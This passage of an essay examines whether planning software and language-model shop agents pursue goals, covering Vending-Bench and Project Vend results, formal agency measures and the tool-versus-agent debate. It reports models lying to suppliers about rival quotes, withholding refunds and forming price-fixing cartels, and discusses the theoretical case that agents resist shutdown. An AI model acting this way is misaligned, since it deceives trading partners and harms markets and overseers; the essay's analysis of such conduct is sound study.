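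Nothing the models did in these ordering experiments looked much like strategy. A pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) came closer. Two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products using Q-learning, which Krueger and colleagues also tested. Each program stored the latest prices and learned only from its own profit. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

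Prices settled well above the competitive level. The two firms typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit they would have made by acting as a monopoly. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The program that cut first usually lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting.

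High prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, since Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning program sometimes cooperated only by mistake. The forced price cut is better evidence, because it shows how one program's behaviour depends on the other's. Calvano and colleagues also found that prices fell when the programs gave less weight to future profits, as the theory of collusion predicts. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market to learn this behaviour, and few real markets stay the same for that long.

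### Language models behind the counter

Language models already know about bargaining and cartels, so they do not need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice to learn about them. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether they can run a simulated vending machine business, which involves ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Most failures in this first version were logistical. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived while they were still on the way, and could not restock the machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business was closing, and sent an emergency email protesting against the $2 daily fee. The benchmark *AutoVend* (2026) lists goods in transit separately in its daily report.

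Language-model agents have struggled to run real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It made no profit because of mistakes and exploitable discounts, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). A later phase went better, but the company had changed the model, instructions, tools and division of work all at once, so it is unclear which change helped. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how Wall Street Journal journalists talked another shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. In September 2026 an AI-run store in San Francisco was losing money fast, according to an SFGate report relayed by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

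More calculating behaviour has appeared in simulations by Andon Labs, the startup that created Vending-Bench. In the current version, each model runs its business for a simulated year and deals with suppliers who may try to cheat it (Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*). Claude Opus 4.6 was told to "do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" and ended with $8,017, more than its rivals, BusinessDay reported. It falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount. It also held back refunds and cited competing price quotes it had never received, according to the unofficial site Claude World.

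Later models showed no steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no such deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which also earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist. In five runs in which several models competed and could email one another, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, GPT-5.5 never did, and Fable 5 finished behind both.

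In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more opportunities to propose a deal. But a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

In the newest competition results, from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. A headline that Opus 5 had colluded with rivals to win therefore overstated the evidence. Opus 5's record average of $11,182 came from the version of the test without competitors, though Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents it as a result of the competition. The price agreements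 were also fragile. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and Opus 5 broke truces and invented supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

Business losses may encourage misconduct by AI agents. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small firms run by AI agents, and many of the firms went bankrupt after ordinary coordination failures. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent picks, and that the available tools were often harmful. Because the researchers chose which tools to provide, the experiment cannot show whether agents would look for harmful ones unprompted.

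The shop logs are good evidence that the models made false statements, because anyone can compare the quotes the models claimed to have with the ones suppliers sent. They are also good evidence of price agreements, since the emails include both proposals and replies. Motives are harder to establish. Andon Labs calls some of Fable 5's conduct "power-seeking", partly because of a logged plan to sell to a competitor wholesale and "control the supply chain", but many human wholesalers have similar plans. No log could establish Andon Labs' more general claim that models "want" to misbehave when training rewards it.

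Fable 5's written reasoning is more suggestive. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions. Fable 5 also wrote that its customers were simulated, so it might act differently in a real shop.

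All these agents tried to make money because they were instructed to, but the instructions did not tell the models to lie. Calvano and colleagues could learn more from their much simpler programs because they intervened and watched how the programs responded. A similar test would give the shop agents a supplier whose prices never change and check whether a model stops inventing competing offers once they no longer bring a discount.

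## Whether these systems pursue goals

If a shop agent stopped inventing rival offers once they no longer brought a discount, it was probably inventing them to get the discount. Whether ordinary planning software pursues goals is less clear. An order-up-to rule keeps a warehouse stocked despite theft, late trucks and busy weeks, which looks purposeful, yet the rule consists of one subtraction. Under Karnofsky's definition, the rule is an agent once it places its own orders, but so is a script that sends email.

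Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed stricter conditions for pursuing a goal. Their definitions sometimes conflict, and the papers that introduce them use toy problems, such as a mouse looking for cheese, rather than commercial planners. The conclusions below about warehouse and airline systems therefore come from applying the definitions rather than from published measurements.

### Two ways to predict an order

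The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that whether something has a goal depends on how best to predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes two of his strategies. Under the physical stance, an observer predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Under the intentional stance, the observer treats it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws predict the curve of its path, which an observer couldn't predict just by assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground.

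The better strategy can depend on who is predicting. An engineer with the tomato warehouse's code can work out tomorrow's order by subtraction. A supplier without the code could predict it fairly well by assuming the warehouse wants enough stock for three days. The airline's crew solver is hard to predict mechanically even with the code, because nobody could go through its list of work sequences by hand. But a dispatcher who assumes it wants the cheapest legal plan can predict that it will drop the Seattle flight whenever staffing it would cost more than the penalty.

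Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between the two strategies into a probability. One set of models describes devices, which map what they sense directly to an action. Another describes agents, which choose actions that serve some goal and occasionally make mistakes. Let $D$ be the average probability that the device models give to the observed behaviour, and $G$ the same for the agent models. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, then

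$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{G}{G + D}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. Their method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the shortest path was 36. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the method classified it as a device. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's path better than assuming that it wants to avoid walls.

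Dennett's borderline case was the thermostat, where the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The tomato formula is similar. The rule "order the difference between 360 and the inventory position" and the goal "minimize the cost of holding stock and running short" are both short. When the formula is the cheapest policy, both descriptions predict the same orders, so nobody could choose between them by looking at past orders.

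A neural network trained to place orders would probably be classified as an agent. Orseau and colleagues make this point about the network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of that network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

### Systems that return to a target

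*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) looks at the behavior of a whole physical system instead of searching for a goal inside one part of it. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A team of builders with a blueprint is an example, because they will rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down. A satellite is not, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

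The tomato warehouse is an optimizing system if we include its supplier and their trucks. If a driver drops 50 cases and staff record the loss, the next order is 50 cases larger, and stock is back to normal when it arrives. The warehouse is also easy to retarget, since replacing 360 with 500 in one line of code gives it a different target. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system too, but no change that small would send it somewhere else.

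*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, describes another test, part of which measures whether a system's goal stays stable when someone tries to redirect it. The warehouse's program would do badly on that part because anyone with a password can overwrite its target.

In Flint's terms, a metastable failure begins when a shock pushes a system out of its basin. For the airline's crew desk, the edge of the basin was a backlog of 200 changes. Flint's account can therefore help predict collapses, whether or not anything in the system has a goal.

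Flint's definition of optimization doesn't identify which part of a system has the goal, and Flint argues that this question often has no answer. A tree grows toward its full size and recovers from losing branches, but no separate part of it optimizes the rest.

### Changing what an action achieves

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for agency that can single out parts of a system. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, a property called counterfactual adaptation. A policy is the whole rule that turns information into actions, so a different action alone does not show that the policy has changed.

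One test of whether a system pursues a goal is whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize its profit passes, because it would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe as well as a valve would fails the test, because it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider.

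The thermostat also fails to qualify as an agent on its own. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. However, designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from such a process.

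A system can also change its policy for reasons unrelated to a goal, so the formal procedure includes further checks. Suppose an ordering program changes its policy when deliveries slow down. The tester then arranges for the same goods to arrive whatever the program orders, and gives it a chance to learn this. If its policy still changes when deliveries slow down, influencing what arrives was not the reason for the change.

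Another test can show whether the program pursues stock for its own sake or as a means to profit. If the program adapts when the tester changes how orders affect stock, the tester can make profit independent of stock and repeat the changes. If the program then stops adapting, it was using stock only as a means to profit. The result depends on which variables the tester includes. If the tester's model leaves out profit, stock will look like the final goal.

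### A score worked by hand

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's idea to calculate a number. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a particular objective than by guessing at random.

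Suppose a store's stock of rice is low on half of all mornings and high on the other half. The store should order when stock is low and wait when it is high. The objective gives 1 point for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, and the store's controller makes the right choice 80% of the time in both states.

To predict the controller, the observer needs a model of how something with this objective behaves, and it may not be very good at achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues use a family of models, one for each level of competence. Each model is as random as it can be at that level, so that it includes no other assumptions. In this example, the model's probability of making the right choice is

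$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the level of competence. At $\beta = 0$ the model tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfection. The model that fits this controller best has $\beta = \ln 2$, because $2/(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.8$.

The accuracy of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the controller actually did. For this model, the average is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. For a coin toss, it is $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The controller's score is the difference:

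$$\text{MEG} = -0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$$

If the controller were always right, the best model would predict every choice with certainty, so its accuracy would be $\ln 1 = 0$. The controller would then score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. MacDermott and colleagues get the same accuracy and score for a mouse that goes left or right to find cheese.

A controller's score means little without the objective it was measured against. A controller that ordered every morning would be right half the time and would score 0, but it would score 0.69 if the objective rewarded ordering regardless of stock.

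MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect. If the objective rewarded rainy days, every ordering policy would do equally well, so assuming the system pursued that objective would predict its orders no better than a coin toss. A program that forecasts umbrella sales also scores 0 for those sales if nobody acts on its forecasts, however accurate they are. If a store uses the forecasts to stock umbrellas, the program can affect sales and could score above 0.

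Their measure also gives equal scores for reliably maximizing an objective and reliably minimizing it. If a programming error made the rice controller order only when stock was high, the controller would be wrong every morning and still score 0.69. The measure shows how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and being wrong every time by accident is as unlikely as being right every time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark systems that do worse than chance, which would give this controller −0.69.

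The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so the raw scores of a corner shop and an airline are not comparable. A controller that made a perfect choice every morning for a year could score 365 × 0.69, or about 253. Scores also tend to be lower when the objective is easy to achieve. In an experiment with a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues lengthened the goal region from one square to three, and the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. Similarly, full shelves in a warehouse with plenty of spare stock would be little evidence of a goal, because almost any ordering policy would keep them full.

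### Five planners and half-size deliveries

The score describes a system's behaviour only under the conditions tested. Systems that used to behave alike can behave differently when those conditions change. Suppose suppliers start delivering half of every order and cancelling the rest. Kenton and colleagues' test gives these results for five kinds of planner.

| Planner | Does its policy adapt by itself? | Where other adaptation comes from |
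|---|---|---|
| Fixed order-up-to rule | No | Staff who set the target and the rule |
| Rolling-horizon optimizer | Only if it re-estimates the share delivered | Staff who maintain its model |
| Self-retraining forecaster | Yes, toward accurate forecasts | Staff who choose what it predicts |
| Frozen policy from reinforcement learning | Usually not | Further training |
| Language-model agent | It can, but may not | New instructions or further training |

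The tomato warehouse sells 100 cases a day and uses a fixed order-up-to rule. When half of each order fails to arrive, the inventory position falls by the missing amount, and the rule orders replacements. Daily orders rise from 100 cases to 150, then 175, and settle at 200, of which 100 arrive. Deliveries match sales again, but the rule still counts every case on order as if it would arrive, so stock settles 200 cases below its usual level. The warehouse used to have 60 cases left just before each delivery, and now it owes its stores 140.

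The orders have changed without a change in the policy, so the rule fails the test, as the thermostat does. The warehouse is still an optimizing system in Flint's sense, though it now settles at a different level of stock.

Staff who knew about the change could rewrite the rule to count only half the goods on order and then order twice the remaining gap. This would restore the 60 cases of safety stock, and daily orders would still settle at 200. A supplier who saw only those long-run orders could not tell whether anyone had rewritten the rule.

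A rolling-horizon optimizer makes a new plan each run, but its model of deliveries may be as fixed as the tomato warehouse's target. If the model assumes that orders arrive in full, every new plan repeats that mistake. If the software estimates the delivered share from recent receipts, its policy changes with the estimate. It might then shift orders to a more reliable supplier, even if nobody programmed that response. But it can adapt only to changes that its model represents. If the supplier started sending damaged tins and the model had no term for damage, staff would have to add one.

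The self-retraining forecaster adapts, but in a way that empties the cherry shop. Suppose the shop still resets its daily order every two days to the average of those two days' sales, and only half of each order arrives. It orders 10 kilos a day, receives 5 and sells all 5, so the first reset cuts the daily order to 5 kilos. After five resets, the daily order is about 0.3 kilos.

The forecaster may still be pursuing a goal, but that goal would be accuracy instead of sales. Kenton and colleagues classify a similar component, the "critic" in a common reinforcement learning design, as an agent. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and its only objective is to match the actual reward. A forecaster that retrains to reduce its errors fits the same description.

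Combining a forecaster with an optimizer can produce a goal that neither has alone. Kenton and colleagues analyze a recommender that shows people whatever a model of them predicts will get the most clicks. If developers fit the model to past behaviour, a change in how recommendations influence people changes the model and therefore what the recommender shows. Kenton and colleagues say this can mean the system influences people in a goal-directed way. Similarly, if full displays make a store's customers buy more and the forecaster learns this, a profit-maximizing optimizer could fill the displays to raise demand.

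Kenton and colleagues say that a reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but that the training process is one, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. Andaz and colleagues did get different policies from their two simulators, one with full deliveries and one with short deliveries.

But the policy trained with short deliveries can also treat unreliable suppliers differently without any change in its weights. Whether the program adapts when a supplier becomes unreliable depends on whether "policy" means the weights, which stay fixed, or how the program orders from that supplier, which may change. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably classify the program as an agent under either definition, because a short objective predicts its orders and a mechanical description would be very long.

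A language-model agent can read a delivery note, notice that half the tomatoes are missing, and then double its order, complain or look for another supplier. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans are easy to test because a tester can tell them that the effects of their actions have changed. A tester can tell language models too, although they may not use the information well. The untrained models in the beer game, for example, neglected goods that were on the way. Because of agent bullwhip, a tester would also have to repeat the experiment many times.

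A bad order could mean that the model can't do the arithmetic, or that it can but doesn't use it when ordering. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) separate these explanations by first measuring a model's abilities on smaller tasks. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its abilities toward a given goal. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed. In the warehouse example, a tester could ask the model how many cases will arrive if the supplier sends half of a 200-case order, then check whether the model uses the answer when it orders.

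### Whether a supply chain has a goal of its own

The total cost of a supply chain can rise even when every firm in it minimizes its own cost. Suppose two firms each spend $10 a day when both order smoothly. A firm that orders erratically saves itself $1 a day but adds $3 a day to the other firm's costs. Each firm is better off ordering erratically whatever the other does, so both do it. Each then spends $12 a day, and the total rises from $20 to $24.

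On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, each firm scores 0.69 for minimizing its own cost. The pair also gets the maximum score, 2 × 0.69 or about 1.39, for minimizing total cost, because the firms reliably reach the highest possible total cost. It would be odd to conclude that the supply chain aims to maximize its total cost. Adding a minus sign to the score would show that the firms do worse than chance, but not whether the total influences what they do.

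Changing the effects of the firms' orders shows which costs they respond to. If more flexible equipment reduced the harm that one firm's erratic ordering does to the other from $3 to 50 cents, both firms would still save $1 by ordering erratically, so they would continue. The total cost, which this behaviour used to maximize, would fall to $19, the lowest possible. If erratic ordering instead began to cost the firm that did it $1, both firms would stop. They respond to their own costs but not to the total, so by Kenton and colleagues' test, the two firms are agents and the supply chain is not.

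A contract to split the total cost equally would give each firm a reason to order smoothly. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would then classify the firms as one agent, because it groups decisions by the objective they serve. Kenton and colleagues treat such merging as an error, since the procedure also merges a person and a robot that share an objective. In a supply chain, however, the contract may be intended to make the firms act as one.

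The number of agents also depends on how detailed the model is. Kenton and colleagues count the critic and the component that acts on its output as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model. Similarly, passengers might see an airline as one agent, while its engineers see a dispatch program and a crew program with separate objectives.

Under Flint's definition, the supply chain is an optimizing system whose target is for orders to match demand. It qualifies because every stage in the four-stage beer example settled at 8 cases a week from week 21, and the chain would settle in the same way after other lasting changes in demand. The definition does not give the chain a cost objective, so it includes no penalty for the factory's wild swings before the chain settled.

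Measuring the goal-directedness of a real supply chain would be difficult. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running different policies in the same environment, so records of past orders are not enough. A retailer could use the simulators in which it trains its ordering policies. But a simulator like Andaz and colleagues' leaves out how a retailer's orders affect its suppliers' stock, and a measurement of the whole chain would need to include that effect.

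### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that people can describe a goal in more or less detail, and behaviour rarely shows which description is right. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A warehouse that never runs out of tomatoes may be minimizing its costs or keeping its shelves full.

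Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual models include a single agent and treat everything else as chance. When agents respond to one another, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. If each of the four firms in the beer game chooses among 50 order sizes, there are 6.25 million possible combinations of orders in a single week. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

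They doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about other methods, because a network can contain information that one kind of classifier fails to find.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion. To decide whether a thermostat is an agent, an observer must choose where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing so. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property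 of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

The best reply is that a measurement that depends on a frame can still be objective once the frame is fixed. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and may be moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both speeds. Similarly, anyone who uses the same objective, decisions and conditions will get a score of 0.19 for the rice controller. The definition of "agent" also doesn't affect whether a fixed rule leaves the warehouse 140 cases behind after deliveries halve.

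The purpose of a measurement often determines the frame. Suppose a supplier wants to know how a customer's orders will respond to short deliveries. The supplier can treat the customer's software as fixed if the shortage will last a weekend, but should include the staff who would reprogram it if the shortage will last two years. The customer can therefore be treated as an agent over two years, even if it responds as mechanically as a thermostat over a weekend.

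Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. Their objection about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A tester could raise the cost of storage and see whether stock levels fall, which would distinguish a goal of minimizing costs from a goal of keeping shelves full. But however many tests are run, other descriptions of the goal will still fit all the results.

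A system's internal activity can provide evidence about whether it pursues a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid. They trained small networks to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. However, altering the internal activity in a single layer did not change the model's choices, so it is not yet clear that the map guides its moves.

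A shop with phantom inventory makes the same kind of mistake. If its software orders no mustard because the record shows six jars that aren't there, the software is acting correctly on a false record. Engineers can read that record directly, along with the forecast and the objective function. But they would still have to run an experiment, such as halving the deliveries in a simulation, to find out how the software responds to a change that its model leaves out.

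## What the tool–agent distinction predicts and what happened

Experiments of that kind are rare, but the failures at airlines, retailers and Amazon's cloud business left records of how planning software behaved when people stepped in. Those records are relevant to the debate over tools and agents. Karnofsky thought a tool might give wrong answers but would have no reason to trick its users. His critics doubted that tools were that safe or would remain tools for long. Other writers trace harm to the way systems interact, whether or not any of them is an agent.

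### Why a tool would have no reason to mislead

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* relies on the fact that a tool's instructions don't tell it to bring about a high score. The tool only calculates which action would score highest and displays the result, so nothing in it favours a misleading display. It may still misread the question and rank the wrong option first. The tomato program that overlooked the 150 cases in transit would propose an order of 250 cases instead of 100, and a buyer who knew about the delivery could reject the proposal.

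Some people had objected that a tool needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action that could do harm. Karnofsky replied that a tool works with the data it has and, if more would help, can recommend collecting it and explain why. For example, the cherry shop could learn how much its customers want by stocking 12 kilos for a few days. A tool would propose this test and estimate the wasted fruit, while an agent would place the larger order. Karnofsky added that people could let the software skip some reviews once they had seen that the steps worked as intended. Amazon similarly tested its buying algorithms while staff could still override them, before it automated whole categories.

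Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would probably ignore theories of safe agents too, so the remedy was security measures against them. This answer fits ordering software poorly, because DoorDash and Amazon didn't need to be reckless to make the business decision to take people out of most purchasing.

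Karnofsky had also guessed that something like the tool–agent distinction explained why AI researchers were unconcerned about the values of advanced AI. He later wrote on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, that getting to know the field had changed his view (Karnofsky, 2016). He had changed his mind about the researchers, but not necessarily about tools.

### What approval misses and what it costs

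Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that showing someone a plan is easy to describe in English, but a programmer has to turn it into a formula, which can have consequences nobody intended. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks a powerful program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program scores each answer by what would happen after the patient reads it. The program tells the patient that they will soon die, because this would lead them to despair and commit suicide, removing the disease at no cost.

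The cherry software has a much milder form of this fault. Its low forecasts come true, so a manager who checks them against sales will find no error.

Users can't check every explanation, and reviewers who can't follow a calculation have to take the answer on trust. The chess program Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its reason would be a search through billions of possible continuations. At Amazon, explaining a change in stock levels to a supplier could take hundreds of hours.

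Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software usually works by making suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the user. He thought that consulting a person usually takes too much time and effort or adds too little. But he conceded that he could not yet say precisely how much a person adds by approving a machine's suggestion.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that competition will remove the step where a person approves the software's output. As software gets faster, that person accounts for a growing share of the delay. Suppose an airline's solver needs 30 minutes to produce a crew plan and a scheduler needs 10 minutes to approve it. A solver that finishes in one minute cuts the total from 40 minutes to 11, and approval is then 91% of the total. The plan also goes further out of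 date while it waits for approval. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where firms such as Knight Capital don't have time for many human checks, so losses can mount before anyone works out what has gone wrong.

Ten minutes hardly matter for a grocery order that takes two days to arrive, and the pressure there comes from volume. If Amazon's buyers spent ten seconds a day on each of 100 million products, the company would need about 35,000 of them working eight-hour days.

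Ordering has moved in the direction Gwern describes, though unevenly. DoorDash has automated most purchasing for its convenience stores, while people at Delhaize still review most order proposals for distribution centres. Tools can still be useful. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) introduced order recommendations in some of a chain's stores and left the others unchanged. Service levels, which measure how reliably products are in stock, improved by 2.9% without extra inventory, and managers spent less time on ordering.

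Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect and how to use its computing time. The learned ordering policies that Andaz and colleagues tested only partly support this. They improved by trial and error, but in a simulator built from past records, so they didn't need to experiment on real shops.

Gwern uses Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, to show how advice can amount to action. Drivers ask for directions in order to follow them, so the app changes the traffic it describes. In the Braess example, each of the 4,000 drivers could compare the recommended route with the alternatives and correctly approve it, but they would all still take 80 minutes instead of 65. Checking the route individually wouldn't prevent the delay, which comes from how many drivers take it.

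### Harm without an agent behind it

Two online booksellers' pricing programs can produce a ridiculous price even if each follows a sensible rule. Suppose one always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25% more because customers trust it. Each round multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 textbook passes $23 million after 62 rounds. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention a real textbook that reached that price because algorithms were tracking competitors' prices.

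The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are a normal feature of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, even when every part is well made. These systems are so complex that nobody can foresee how their parts will interact, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in.

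Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. In a group walking to a restaurant, for example, it hardly matters who walks in front, and anyone who wanders off will catch up. A control loop keeps the process on course. In an industry, that loop may be competition, which favours firms that automate, so persuading one firm to stop automating may achieve little. Critch doesn't treat these processes as agents. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the concept, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than particular firms do.

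Critch also suggests that tight coupling can lead to more of it, because patches for the problems it causes often add further couplings. For example, IndiGo routinely moves crews as passengers and swaps aircraft to maintain a tight schedule.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this way of explaining harm a structural perspective. One of their examples is a planning system, the railway schedules of the First World War. On one interpretation, these interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped the war break out and spread. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but they worked as intended and nobody had misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

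Their other main example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, so better sensors would not have helped. But engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors.

### What each view predicts

Most of these arguments concern AI far more capable than ordering software. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 forum post, examined how well the original predictions about general AI had held up after 11 years. To apply the arguments to planning systems, we have to work out what each implies about software its author may not have had in mind.

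On the agent view, a system that plans to bring about an outcome has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't bring about the outcome afterwards. More resources and fewer restrictions would also help it with almost any goal.

| View | Typical failure | When people intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A wrong answer that users can catch | The system stops or accepts the correction |
| Agent | A plan that serves the objective at people's expense | The system evades correction, acquires resources or adapts around limits |
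| Structural | Trouble in couplings, delays and people's deference to software | The system stops, but the failure may continue |

The structural view is easy to apply too broadly, since almost any failure involves some coupling or delay. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make it easier to test by saying that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk basically the same. If changing one program or company fixes a failure, that counts against a structural explanation.

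### Systems that stopped when told

No planning system resisted correction in any of the documented failures. Engineers switched off several of Amazon's programs during the AWS outage. Southwest's schedulers went back to matching crews by hand, Nike's staff bypassed parts of its demand program, and Tesco rewrote its ordering rule. Companies might prefer not to publicize such resistance, but Southwest's pilots' union, which had strong reason to criticize the airline's systems, didn't describe any. This is unsurprising, because a crew solver chooses among work sequences, none of which keeps the solver running.

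An ordering rule can still look as though it is resisting correction. Suppose the tomato warehouse's manager wants less stock and cuts today's order from 100 cases to 50. The inventory position is now 310 cases instead of 360. After another day's sales of 100 it is 210, so the rule, whose target is still 360, orders 150 and makes up for the whole cut. To keep stock at the lower level this way, the manager would have to cut 50 cases from the proposed order every day. Lowering the target once, from 360 to 310, would have the same effect. The rule would order 50 cases today and 100 a day from then on.

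Stopping the software did not always stop the failure, as the structural view predicts. At AWS, the server manager remained stuck for three hours after engineers repaired the directory. Southwest's crews stayed in the wrong cities whichever program the airline used. When cyberattacks cut off ordering systems at United Natural Foods and Marks and Spencer, stores ran short of products. The software did nothing to prevent its own shutdown, but the companies depended on it too much to do without it for long.

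The tool view's prediction that users will catch wrong answers does worse. A sales manager at Vicor did catch one by asking a customer about its plans. But managers at Tesco reviewed the forecasts every day and missed the amplification, because no single forecast was wrong. IndiGo's managers kept a roster without enough slack, whether or not the software warned them. The human check failed at both Tesco and IndiGo without anyone being tricked.

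Tesco also fits the structural view poorly, since the company removed much of the amplification by changing one of its own rules. Similarly, IndiGo's own choices mattered, because other Indian airlines operated smoothly under the duty rules it could not meet. Southwest fits the view better, because other airlines used the same crew software through the same storm without trouble. Cisco also fits better, because its customers had reason to duplicate orders during a shortage regardless of who forecast demand.

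A structural cause doesn't excuse the people involved. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that the word "structural" seems to suggest that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. At IndiGo, competition rewarded tight rosters, but managers chose to keep them despite almost two years' notice.

### Hoarding, limits and lies

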